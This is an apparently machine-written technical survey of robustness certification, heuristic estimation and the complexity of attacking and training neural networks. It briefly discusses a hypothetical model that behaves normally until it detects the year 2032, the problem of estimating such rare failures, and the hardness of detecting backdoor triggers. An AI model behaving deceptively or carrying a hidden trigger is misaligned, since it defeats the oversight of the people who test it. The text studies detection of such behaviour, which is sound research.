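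If all n samples agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because any smaller p_A would produce n agreeing samples with probability below α. For n = 100,000 the bound is 0.999931, and the certified radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that so many samples can certify for any input, even if f is constant and g is therefore robust at every distance. Doubling the radius to 7.62σ requires a lower bound within about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, which takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to take 100,000 samples for one ImageNet photograph, and at that speed certifying the doubled radius would take about 20,000 years.

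Reducing the error probability is much easier. With 100,000 agreeing samples, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only shrinks the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. Sampling indeed can never give certainty, but by these figures the radius limits the method much more than the error rate does.

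### Why the hardness theorems still hold

The certificate applies to g rather than to f, the classifier in the hardness theorems. Suppose f is the earlier network with four units per clause, built for a formula with 300 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, and the alarm threshold is between (m − 1)/3 and m/3. Suppose also that f first moves any input outside the unit box to the nearest point of the box. The alarm goes off at the corner that represents the satisfying assignment, so f is not robust on the box.

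Rounding an input never lowers the output, so the alarm can go off only at inputs that round to that corner. Gaussian noise around the centre is equally likely to round to each of the 2³⁰⁰ corners. Almost certainly, none of the 100,000 samples will set off the alarm, and the algorithm will certify that g gives no alarm within 3.81σ. The certificate is correct for g, but it doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. Sampling estimates a proportion, using a number of samples that does not depend on the number of inputs, but the NP-hard problem is to decide whether any bad input exists.

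The user must therefore deploy g, which runs f many times for each prediction. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by changing an input so that the vote is nearly tied.

More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

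| Euclidean radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A distance of 1 is enough to change each of 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

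Recent work tries to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates how the noise passes through it. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. *LipNeXt* uses no sampling, so its certificates are deterministic. Its networks are designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which avoids the NP-hard problem of computing that constant for an arbitrary network, and they scale to a billion parameters.

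### Other distances in high dimension

The radius R is a Euclidean distance, but robustness queries often use a box in which every coordinate may change by up to ε. The corners of a box in d dimensions are at distance ε√d from its centre, so the certificate covers the box only up to ε = R/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which makes √d about 388. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about a third of one brightness level. The common target of ε = 8/255 needs a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel value.

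Other kinds of noise do not remove this factor. In 2020 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each coordinate, the largest certifiable box shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. That same year, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies a box for every base classifier must have a typical size proportional to ε√d in nearly all coordinates.

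These theorems limit the radius for a given amount of noise, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate a larger σ. For example, enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels lets a classifier average blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise by a factor of four. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the certified box keeps its size if σ grows by the same factor.

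Smoothing works better when distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes. The Laplace-bridged paper lists earlier results for this distance on CIFAR-10, where uniform noise certified 59.4% of images at radius 1 and Laplace noise certified 38.8%. Both figures depend on training the base classifier with noise. Without that training, uniform noise certified 10.4%, about the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

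### Presuming independence

A smoothing certificate can be false because the samples were unrepresentative. A heuristic argument is based on the structure of a network, as a proof is, but it may assume that two quantities are unrelated because nobody has pointed out a connection, and its conclusion can be false if they are related.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the heuristic estimator, an algorithm that guesses a mathematical quantity and revises the guess when given further arguments. By default it treats quantities as independent. The paper's main open problem is whether such an estimator can accept all the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.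 If it can predict that further arguments will raise its estimate by 5 on average, it should already have added 5.

An argument weaker than proof can be much shorter than a resolution proof, as random 3-SAT formulas illustrate. A formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 random clauses almost certainly has only exponentially long resolution refutations. But a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This one-line calculation is good evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable and that the corresponding clause network is robust.

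The argument is also easy to defeat. Somebody could pick an assignment first and then draw all 6,000 clauses from those it satisfies. The formula would be satisfiable, but the calculation would still give 10⁻⁴⁷. A better argument would have to account for most variables appearing more often with the sign that agrees with the hidden assignment.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for example, he would expect an explanation. In 2025 Eric Neyman turned a version of this principle into a formal conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

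The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates all map different inputs to different outputs. For a reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
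- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a 1/1024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short string can describe.

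The advice string π need not be a proof. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding P is coNP-complete. To show the hardness, take any circuit D with n input bits and build a reversible circuit that leaves (x, y, z) unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips all the bits of z otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (The original post has "satisfiable" here, apparently by mistake.) Under the conjecture, V may accept some circuits without the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits, so short explanations could exist even for true statements that have no short proof.

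Neyman gives an example in which V must make such mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. There are only 2ⁿ relevant cases, each with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Nothing beyond the unchanged bits explains why a particular circuit has the property. V must accept all the circuits that have it, so it will presumably accept the other 63% too. An accepted argument therefore shows only that the property is plausible, which is weak protection against someone who designs the circuit to deceive.

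No proof or refutation appears to have been published. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda nevertheless lists proving it as an open problem. The wording may also need to change. In an earlier version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, which a verifier could check well enough by trying a few random inputs. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, has written that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits often had property P, though he considers this very unlikely.

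*refuting NCP*, a collection of personal notes from outside ARC, predicts that the principle holds for roughly compressible systems but not in general. The forum post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The conjecture is therefore stronger than it seems, and possibly easier to refute.

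### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's practical aim is to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to appear in tests. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling N random inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set up a test problem with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The model receives random input and always outputs its top-scoring token (a word or part of a word). The task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular rare token. Importance sampling, one family of methods, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the bias this introduces. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each sampled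 internal activation vector into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It presumes the two are independent and combines every part with every remainder, so ten thousand samples yield a hundred million combinations.

Importance sampling had the lower average loss in that paper. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that the comparison first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns zero. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because the parts it combines are uncorrelated but not independent.

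Their own method uses splitting, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be split into nine steps, each with probability 1/10. At each step, the method discards the activation vectors that score lowest for the target token, copies the rest and moves the copies around at random. It was tested against QLD on small models, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates alike, splitting beat QLD on the models with one and four layers and roughly tied with it on the model with two. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

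Other work estimates how often a model that chooses its words at random gives a harmful answer to a fixed input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies this for models that act as agents. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal activations, more likely to end in the failure. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling, including on modern large models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt similar methods from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

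An attacker chooses the input, so a low failure rate on random inputs does not certify robustness. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) therefore proposes searching for input distributions that make failure likely while training the model to fail less often on them. This requires a fast estimate of the failure rate at every step.

### Estimates from the weights

The same post sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights and a short explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. Suppose that a failure requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. The estimator must also be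 "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this term, but it roughly means that the estimate may not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center reached this goal for wide networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means, variances, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the units, without ever running the network.

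Higher-order statistics matter most for rare events. One example is the sum of 100 units max(0, z), where each z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. A normal approximation based only on the mean and variance gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ that the sum exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations. The true probability is about eleven times higher, because each unit's output is skewed towards large values.

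For a fixed depth and accuracy, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, if the network is wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, since ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

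The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order correlations important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

That account also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that no polynomial-time observer learns more from its code than from its input-output behaviour. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms, which requires observing the training process.

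## Attacking a network compared with building a robust one

The certification methods described so far take a network as given. A defender can also change the network by training it until no attack works. In the worst case, training such a network belongs to a higher complexity class than attacking one, but this is weaker evidence that defenders are at a disadvantage than it sounds.

### Counting quantifiers

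The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their statements. The objects in these statements must have short descriptions, and the final condition must be quick to check.

- An attacker asks whether *there is* a perturbation that changes the label (NP).
- A verifier asks whether *every* perturbation leaves the label unchanged (coNP).
- A trainer asks whether *there are* weights such that *every* perturbation leaves the label unchanged. This is a question in Sigma-2-P, the second level of the hierarchy.

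If the order is "for every … there is", the problem belongs to the mirror class, Pi-2-P.

A small game shows the extra difficulty. The defender sets a variable s, then the attacker sets a variable y, and the attacker wins if the clauses (s or y) and (s or not-y) are both true. The defender wins by setting s to false, because y would then have to be both true and false for the attacker to win. If s is true, the attacker wins with any y. When each player has many variables, the defender has to find a setting of its own variables that leaves an unsatisfiable formula, and even checking one setting is coNP-complete.

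Most theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that each level contains problems that are not in the level below. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest problems in Sigma-2-P, even with an oracle that answers any NP question in one step.

### Robust parameters for one input

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, turned this game into a ReLU network. For inputs of fixed precision, such as image pixels, they proved that attacking a network remains NP-complete, and that deciding whether some permitted setting of its parameters makes it robust at a given input is Sigma-2-P-complete.

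In the construction, the defender's switches are parameters of the network and the attacker's variables are its inputs. The given input is (½, …, ½) and ε is ½, so the attacker can reach any point in the unit box. A coordinate above ½ counts as true. The network can make this sharp distinction because precision is fixed. If values are always at least μ apart, the expression (max(0, z) − max(0, z − μ))/μ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as z is positive. The network outputs class 1 if the formula is true and class 0 otherwise. An extra circuit ensures that it outputs class 0 at the given input. The network is therefore robust exactly when, with the switches set, no assignment to the attacker's variables makes the formula true.

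The switches are the only parameters that the trainer may change, and each must be 0 or 1. This restriction is essential because, if every weight were free, the trainer could set them all to zero and get a constant classifier, which is robust everywhere but useless. Marro and Lombardi do not require accuracy, but let each instance of the problem include its own quick test of which parameter settings are valid. (As printed, the theorem requires that validity "implies" robustness, which is trivially true of any invalid setting, but the proof requires the setting to be both valid and robust.) A realistic test would require accuracy on the training data, and the proof doesn't show that the problem is equally hard with that test.

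### Checking each input at the time of use

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and check each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, does this by running an attack on the input. If the attack finds a point within distance ε that the network labels differently, the method flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower model.

This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose a classifier labels positive numbers "yes" and all others "no", and ε is 0.1. An attacker who moves 0.05 to −0.05 changes the label, but the original 0.05 is within 0.1 of the new input, so Counter-Attack flags −0.05. With an exact attack algorithm, no perturbation of size up to ε can produce a wrong label without a flag. However, the method also flags the unmodified input 0.05, and an attacker can deliberately cause flags by moving inputs close to the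 boundary.

To get past the check, the attacker has to land more than 0.1 beyond the boundary, for example at −0.11, which requires a move of 0.16. In general, an attacker who may move further than ε needs an input that has the wrong label and is itself robust. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such an input is Sigma-2-P-complete. Running the defence only requires an exact attack, which is NP-hard, so the attacker's problem is now in the higher class. But Marro and Lombardi expect the method to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker may move much further than ε.

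Exact attacks are slow, so Marro and Lombardi tested how well fast ones approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained nine small networks with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, using three architectures and three training methods. For each image, they took the nearest adversarial example found by a pool of seven methods, one of which only added random noise, and compared its distance with the optimum from an exact solver. The pool had a thorough version and a quick one, which used the same methods with different settings.

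| Average over nine networks | MNIST, thorough | MNIST, quick | CIFAR-10, thorough | CIFAR-10, quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of the distance | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| R² of a linear fit to the true distance | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

An R² of 1 would mean that a linear correction recovers the true distance exactly. The quick version took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The thorough version and the exact solver together used about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour per pair of image and network.

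These averages leave out the cases where the solver failed to reach the optimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and those may be the harder ones. The inputs were also ordinary test images. An attacker who knows that a defence relies on fast attacks would look for inputs where those attacks fail, and the experiment doesn't measure how common such inputs are.

### Sorting security questions by their quantifiers

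Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies the same counting to many other questions. Each ReLU unit satisfies linear constraints once it is known to be on or off, so a short formula containing only sums and comparisons can describe a whole network. In 1985 Eduardo Sontag proved that deciding statements about real numbers in this language is complete for the level of the hierarchy given by their alternating quantifiers. Any question about a fixed network that can be written this way is therefore at or below the level given by its quantifiers.

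| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can some allowed input produce a forbidden output? | there is | NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when a given input rises? | for every | coNP-complete |
| Does some patch from a finite alphabet force a given class? | there is, for every | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| Does every input have an adversarial example? | for every, there is | In Pi-2-P; hardness open |
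| Can changing at most k weights, with values from a finite grid, repair the network? | there is, for every | In Sigma-2-P; hardness open |

The third question models a search for a backdoor. A trigger is a patch of fixed pixel values that forces a chosen class whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm's proof uses a network whose first score is the number of satisfied clauses, out of m, and whose second score is always m − ½. In the earlier game, the patch covers the pixel that represents s, which was a parameter in Marro and Lombardi's network. With s = 0, at most one of the two clauses can hold, so the second class wins with a score of 1.5 against at most 1 whatever y is, and the patch is a trigger. With s = 1, both clauses hold and the first class wins.

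So unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether a trigger exists by running a robustness verifier on cases it chooses, even if each run took no time. This worst-case result is separate from the cryptographic work on undetectable backdoors. Under its strict definition, a patch that works on 99% of images isn't a trigger, but a network that always answers "cat" has a trigger for "cat" even though nobody planted one.

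The proof requires the patch to take values from a finite alphabet. If pixels may take any real value, setting one to ½ makes both a variable and its negation false in Wurm's network. For example, the clause (u or not-u or u) is true for either value of u, so no patch of zeros and ones is a trigger, but a patch that sets the pixel for u to ½ is. Wurm suggests this effect might explain why detection tools that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the real-valued problem is also Sigma-2-P-hard.

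### When the weights are unknown

All these questions change if the weights are uncertain, as on analog chips or after memory faults. Wurm considers networks of identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. With known weights, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming solves every standard verification problem in polynomial time. If each weight can lie anywhere in a small interval, deciding whether the network can produce a forbidden output is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and theorists suspect it is larger.

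The jump comes from multiplication. If a weight is known to be 3, a unit computes 3x, and any condition on its output is linear in x. If the weight w is also unknown, the unit computes wx, and the condition wx = 1 describes a curve. Two such conditions can encode an irrational number:

ab = 1 and b + b = a.

Substituting gives 2b² = 1, so the only positive solution is b = 1/√2 and a = √2. The corresponding network has an input fixed at 1 and three uncertain weights, a, b and q. One unit multiplies the input by a and another multiplies it by b. The weight q is on two connections, from the input and from the unit with value a, which give the outputs q and qa. An output is forbidden if q = b, qa = 1 and b + b = a. The network can produce a forbidden output, but only with weights that have infinitely many digits.

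When the weights are known, some counterexample lies at a corner of a flat-sided region and has a short description, so it can serve as a short proof. Uncertain weights can make the region curved, and it may then contain no counterexample with a short description. Verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming therefore can't handle uncertain weights by treating them as extra variables. Wurm's theorem also rules out any other polynomial-size encoding as a mixed-integer linear program, unless the existential theory of the reals equals NP.

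The problem stays complete even if the weights are known more precisely, with intervals that shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of parameters. But the proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as they do in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight appears only once and the case where only one weight is uncertain. If the weights are stored digitally, each has finitely many possible values, so one can guess them along with the on/off pattern, which puts the problem back in NP.

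The same distinction affects training. Marro and Lombardi's problem is in Sigma-2-P because valid parameters have short descriptions. Wurm proves only that repairing a network with real-valued weights is in the second level of a corresponding hierarchy for real numbers. In his paper, which dates from late September 2026, he acknowledges using a language model to help formulate problems and draft arguments, though he says he checked every proof.

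### Adversarial training as a game

In practice, trainers rarely search for weights that are provably robust. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training example:

minimise over the weights (maximum over perturbations of the loss).

A natural way to train a robust network is to alternate between gradient ascent, which makes the perturbation more harmful, and gradient descent, which improves the weights. One can ask how hard it is to find a point where this process settles.

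Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study the general version, in which one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small and the other chooses y to make it large. There may be no stable pair of choices, meaning one that satisfies both players. For example, if f(x, y) = (x − y)² and both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the first player wants to match y and the second wants to move away from x. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable pair exists is NP-hard, even approximately.

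They therefore look for an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If δ is small enough compared with ε and the smoothness of f, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is an enormous graph made of separate paths and cycles. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of some path or the start of another. One must exist, but following the path can take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is also PPAD-complete. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because PPAD problems could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

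Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query f's values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Ordinary minimisation of a function with values between −1 and 1 takes only a number of queries proportional to L/ε, where L measures how fast the gradient can change, because every step of gradient descent lowers f, and f cannot fall below −1. With two players, a step by one can undo the other's progress, and the process may cycle.

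The 2020 proof needs constraints that keep x and y close together. Adversarial training has no such constraints, since the perturbation set doesn't depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear f, which is linear in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness without coupled constraints, when every coordinate of x and y ranges freely between 0 and 1.

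Hardness proofs for other games rely on rewarding one player for copying the other. That does not work here because the players have opposite goals, so if one gains by getting closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead represent each bit of a circuit by a distance between x and y, with 1 meaning far apart and 0 meaning close. Some gates may still fail, but only where x and y are close when they should be far apart. The function is built so that any such failure gives a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem. Every local solution therefore solves one of the two hard problems.

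These theorems cover arbitrary smooth functions, and no one has shown that neural network losses include the hard cases. Even a local solution, which can be hard to find, may not give a robust model. In the game (x − y)², the first player's safest choice is x = ½, because the second player can then raise the loss to at most ¼. But at x = y = 0 both gradients are zero, so gradient descent-ascent stops there. That point counts as an approximate local solution, even though the second player could raise the loss to 1 by switching to y = 1.

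### Whether defenders must lose

Marro and Lombardi suggest that new defences fail so often partly because robust training is in a higher complexity class than attacking. They list defences that later attacks broke, including defensive distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples and combinations of weak defences. They also note that solvers for "there is, for every" formulas do much worse in practice than solvers for 3-SAT, and conjecture a similar gap between robust training and attacking.

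The theorems alone do not support this explanation. If a polynomial-time algorithm could attack every network, P would equal NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, and Marro and Lombardi's training problem would also be solvable in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Both may take exponential time, and the training problem, though in a higher class, need not take much longer. With 300 binary inputs and 20 switches, exhaustive search takes up to 2³⁰⁰ steps for the attacker and 2³²⁰ for the trainer, and both are infeasible.

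Real attackers succeed because the networks they face are easy to attack. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments, fast attacks came within a few percent of the best possible distance. Marro and Lombardi also point out that an attacker can study the finished model and needs to fool it on only one input, whereas the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. These advantages could explain the broken defences even if training and attacking were equally hard.

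The trainer doesn't have to solve the worst instances, because they choose the architecture and can look only for weights whose robustness is easy to prove, as certified training does. The problem is then to decide whether there exist weights with a short certificate of robustness. Two consecutive existential quantifiers, one over weights and one over certificates, count as one, so for weights of fixed precision this problem is in NP, the same class as attacking. It may still be hard to solve, and robust weights without a short certificate don't count as solutions.

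## Tasks where a robust classifier exists but cannot be found efficiently

The hardness results for robust training in the previous section concern the worst case over networks and permitted parameters. A learner usually has more freedom, because it receives random examples of a task and may output any classifier. Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn showed in 2019, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, that robust learning can be intractable even then. They constructed classification tasks with three properties:

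- A polynomial-time learner finds a classifier with almost no ordinary error, and a linear classifier is enough.
- Some classifier tolerates large perturbations, and a learner with unlimited time can find one from a modest number of examples.
- Against even small perturbations, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than guessing.

Researchers have proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier for one task, even though such a classifier exists. They proved the same for another task without any assumption, but only for a restricted type of learner.

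### A label hidden behind a pseudorandom generator

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random seed to twice its length, for example from 128 bits to 256 bits. The following steps produce a labelled input.

1. Choose the label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. For label 1, draw a random seed and let w be the generator's output. For label 0, let w be 256 truly random bits.
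3. Encode w with an error-correcting code. This adds redundant bits, so that a decoder can recover w even if somebody changes some of the encoded bits.
4. Put the label in front as an extra coordinate.

A simple code repeats each bit five times and decodes by majority vote, so it corrects any two changed bits. Better codes correct changes to an eighth of the encoded bits while lengthening w by only a constant factor.

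A classifier that reads the first coordinate is always right on unmodified inputs, and ordinary training finds it easily. But an attacker can set this coordinate to 0 on every input, with at most one change per input. The classifier must then distinguish strings that came from the generator from those that didn't using w alone.

A classifier with unlimited time can do this by listing all 2¹²⁸ possible outputs of the generator, decoding the input to get w, and answering 1 if w is on the list. It never errs on label 1. On label 0, it errs only if 256 random bits form a string on the list, which has probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Changing a few encoded bits doesn't affect its answer, because the decoder still recovers the same w. But a computer that checked 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to complete the list.

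No polynomial-time classifier can replace the robust classifier, however much data or computing went into its training. Suppose one did noticeably better than chance after the attacker had erased the label. One could then encode a string of unknown origin, put a 0 in front and run the classifier on the result. Its answer would help to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

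### An efficient classifier with a secret key

No efficient robust classifier exists for this task. To construct a task where one exists but cannot be found efficiently, Bubeck and colleagues use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its output easy to recognise. Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published this generator in 1986. It works with remainders after division by N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

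One version starts from a square and squares it repeatedly, taking the remainder modulo N each time. For every number except the last, it outputs 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. It outputs the last number in full. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 9, the numbers are 9, 4, 16 and 25, so the output is 1, 0, 0, 25.

Anyone who knows p and q can check such an output by working backwards. Each number in the sequence has exactly one square root that is itself a square, and the two primes make it easy to compute. This gives 25, 16, 4 and 9, and the last three are even, even and odd, which matches the output. A long random string would almost certainly fail the check. Without the primes, nobody knows how to take these roots quickly when N has hundreds of digits. The proof assumes that it is hard to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo N, a standard assumption in cryptography.

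A classifier with p and q built in is therefore fast, but a learner would have to discover the key from examples. As first published, this classifier was not robust enough, because the key holder needs the last number intact to compute every root. If an attacker may change ten bits of a 256-bit string, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of changes to try. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out that this search is feasible only for a constant number of changes, and that doing better without a code seems to require solving open problems in number theory. They fixed the construction by adding the error-correcting code.

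Only the efficient classifier needs the code. A classifier with unlimited computing power could tolerate ten bit flips in the raw string, because fewer than one in a billion 256-bit strings are within 20 bit flips of any generator output.

### Hard tasks from weaker assumptions

Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks under weaker assumptions. Let g be a function from n bits to one bit that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance. An input with label 0 encodes a random x with g(x), and one with label 1 encodes x with the opposite bit. The label again appears at the front of the input. Once an attacker erases the label, classifying the input amounts to computing g(x), so no efficient robust classifier exists.

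This result needs no unproved assumption, because most functions are that hard. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from n bits to one bit, far more than there are short programs. However, producing an example requires computing g, so nobody can generate the data efficiently. A variant avoids this problem if one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that map different inputs to different outputs). It replaces x with f(x), where f is the permutation, and g(x) with a bit that is easy to compute from x but not from f(x).

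To make an efficient robust classifier possible, Degwekar and colleagues replace g with a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with a secret key and looks random without it. The key holder decodes the input, computes the function at x and compares the result with the encoded bit. A learner can work out the function's values on its training examples, but those values don't help it classify new ones. If x has 128 bits, the chance that a new x appeared among a trillion training examples is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

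A learner with unlimited time should need only about 140 examples to identify a 128-bit key, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, and its robust classifier stays correct when an eighth of the encoded bits are changed.

A third construction addresses the objection that the learner in these tasks learns nothing about the data except where the label is written. It uses a linear code, a set of bit strings in which the bitwise sum of any two members (without carrying) is also a member. Inputs with label 0 are random members of the code, and inputs with label 1 are random members with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can recover the whole code by solving linear equations, then classify unperturbed inputs perfectly and generate new ones.

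Random bit flips are enough to make this learner fail. Distinguishing a slightly corrupted codeword of a random linear code from a random string is the *learning parity with noise* problem, which cryptographers believe is hard even for someone who knows the code.

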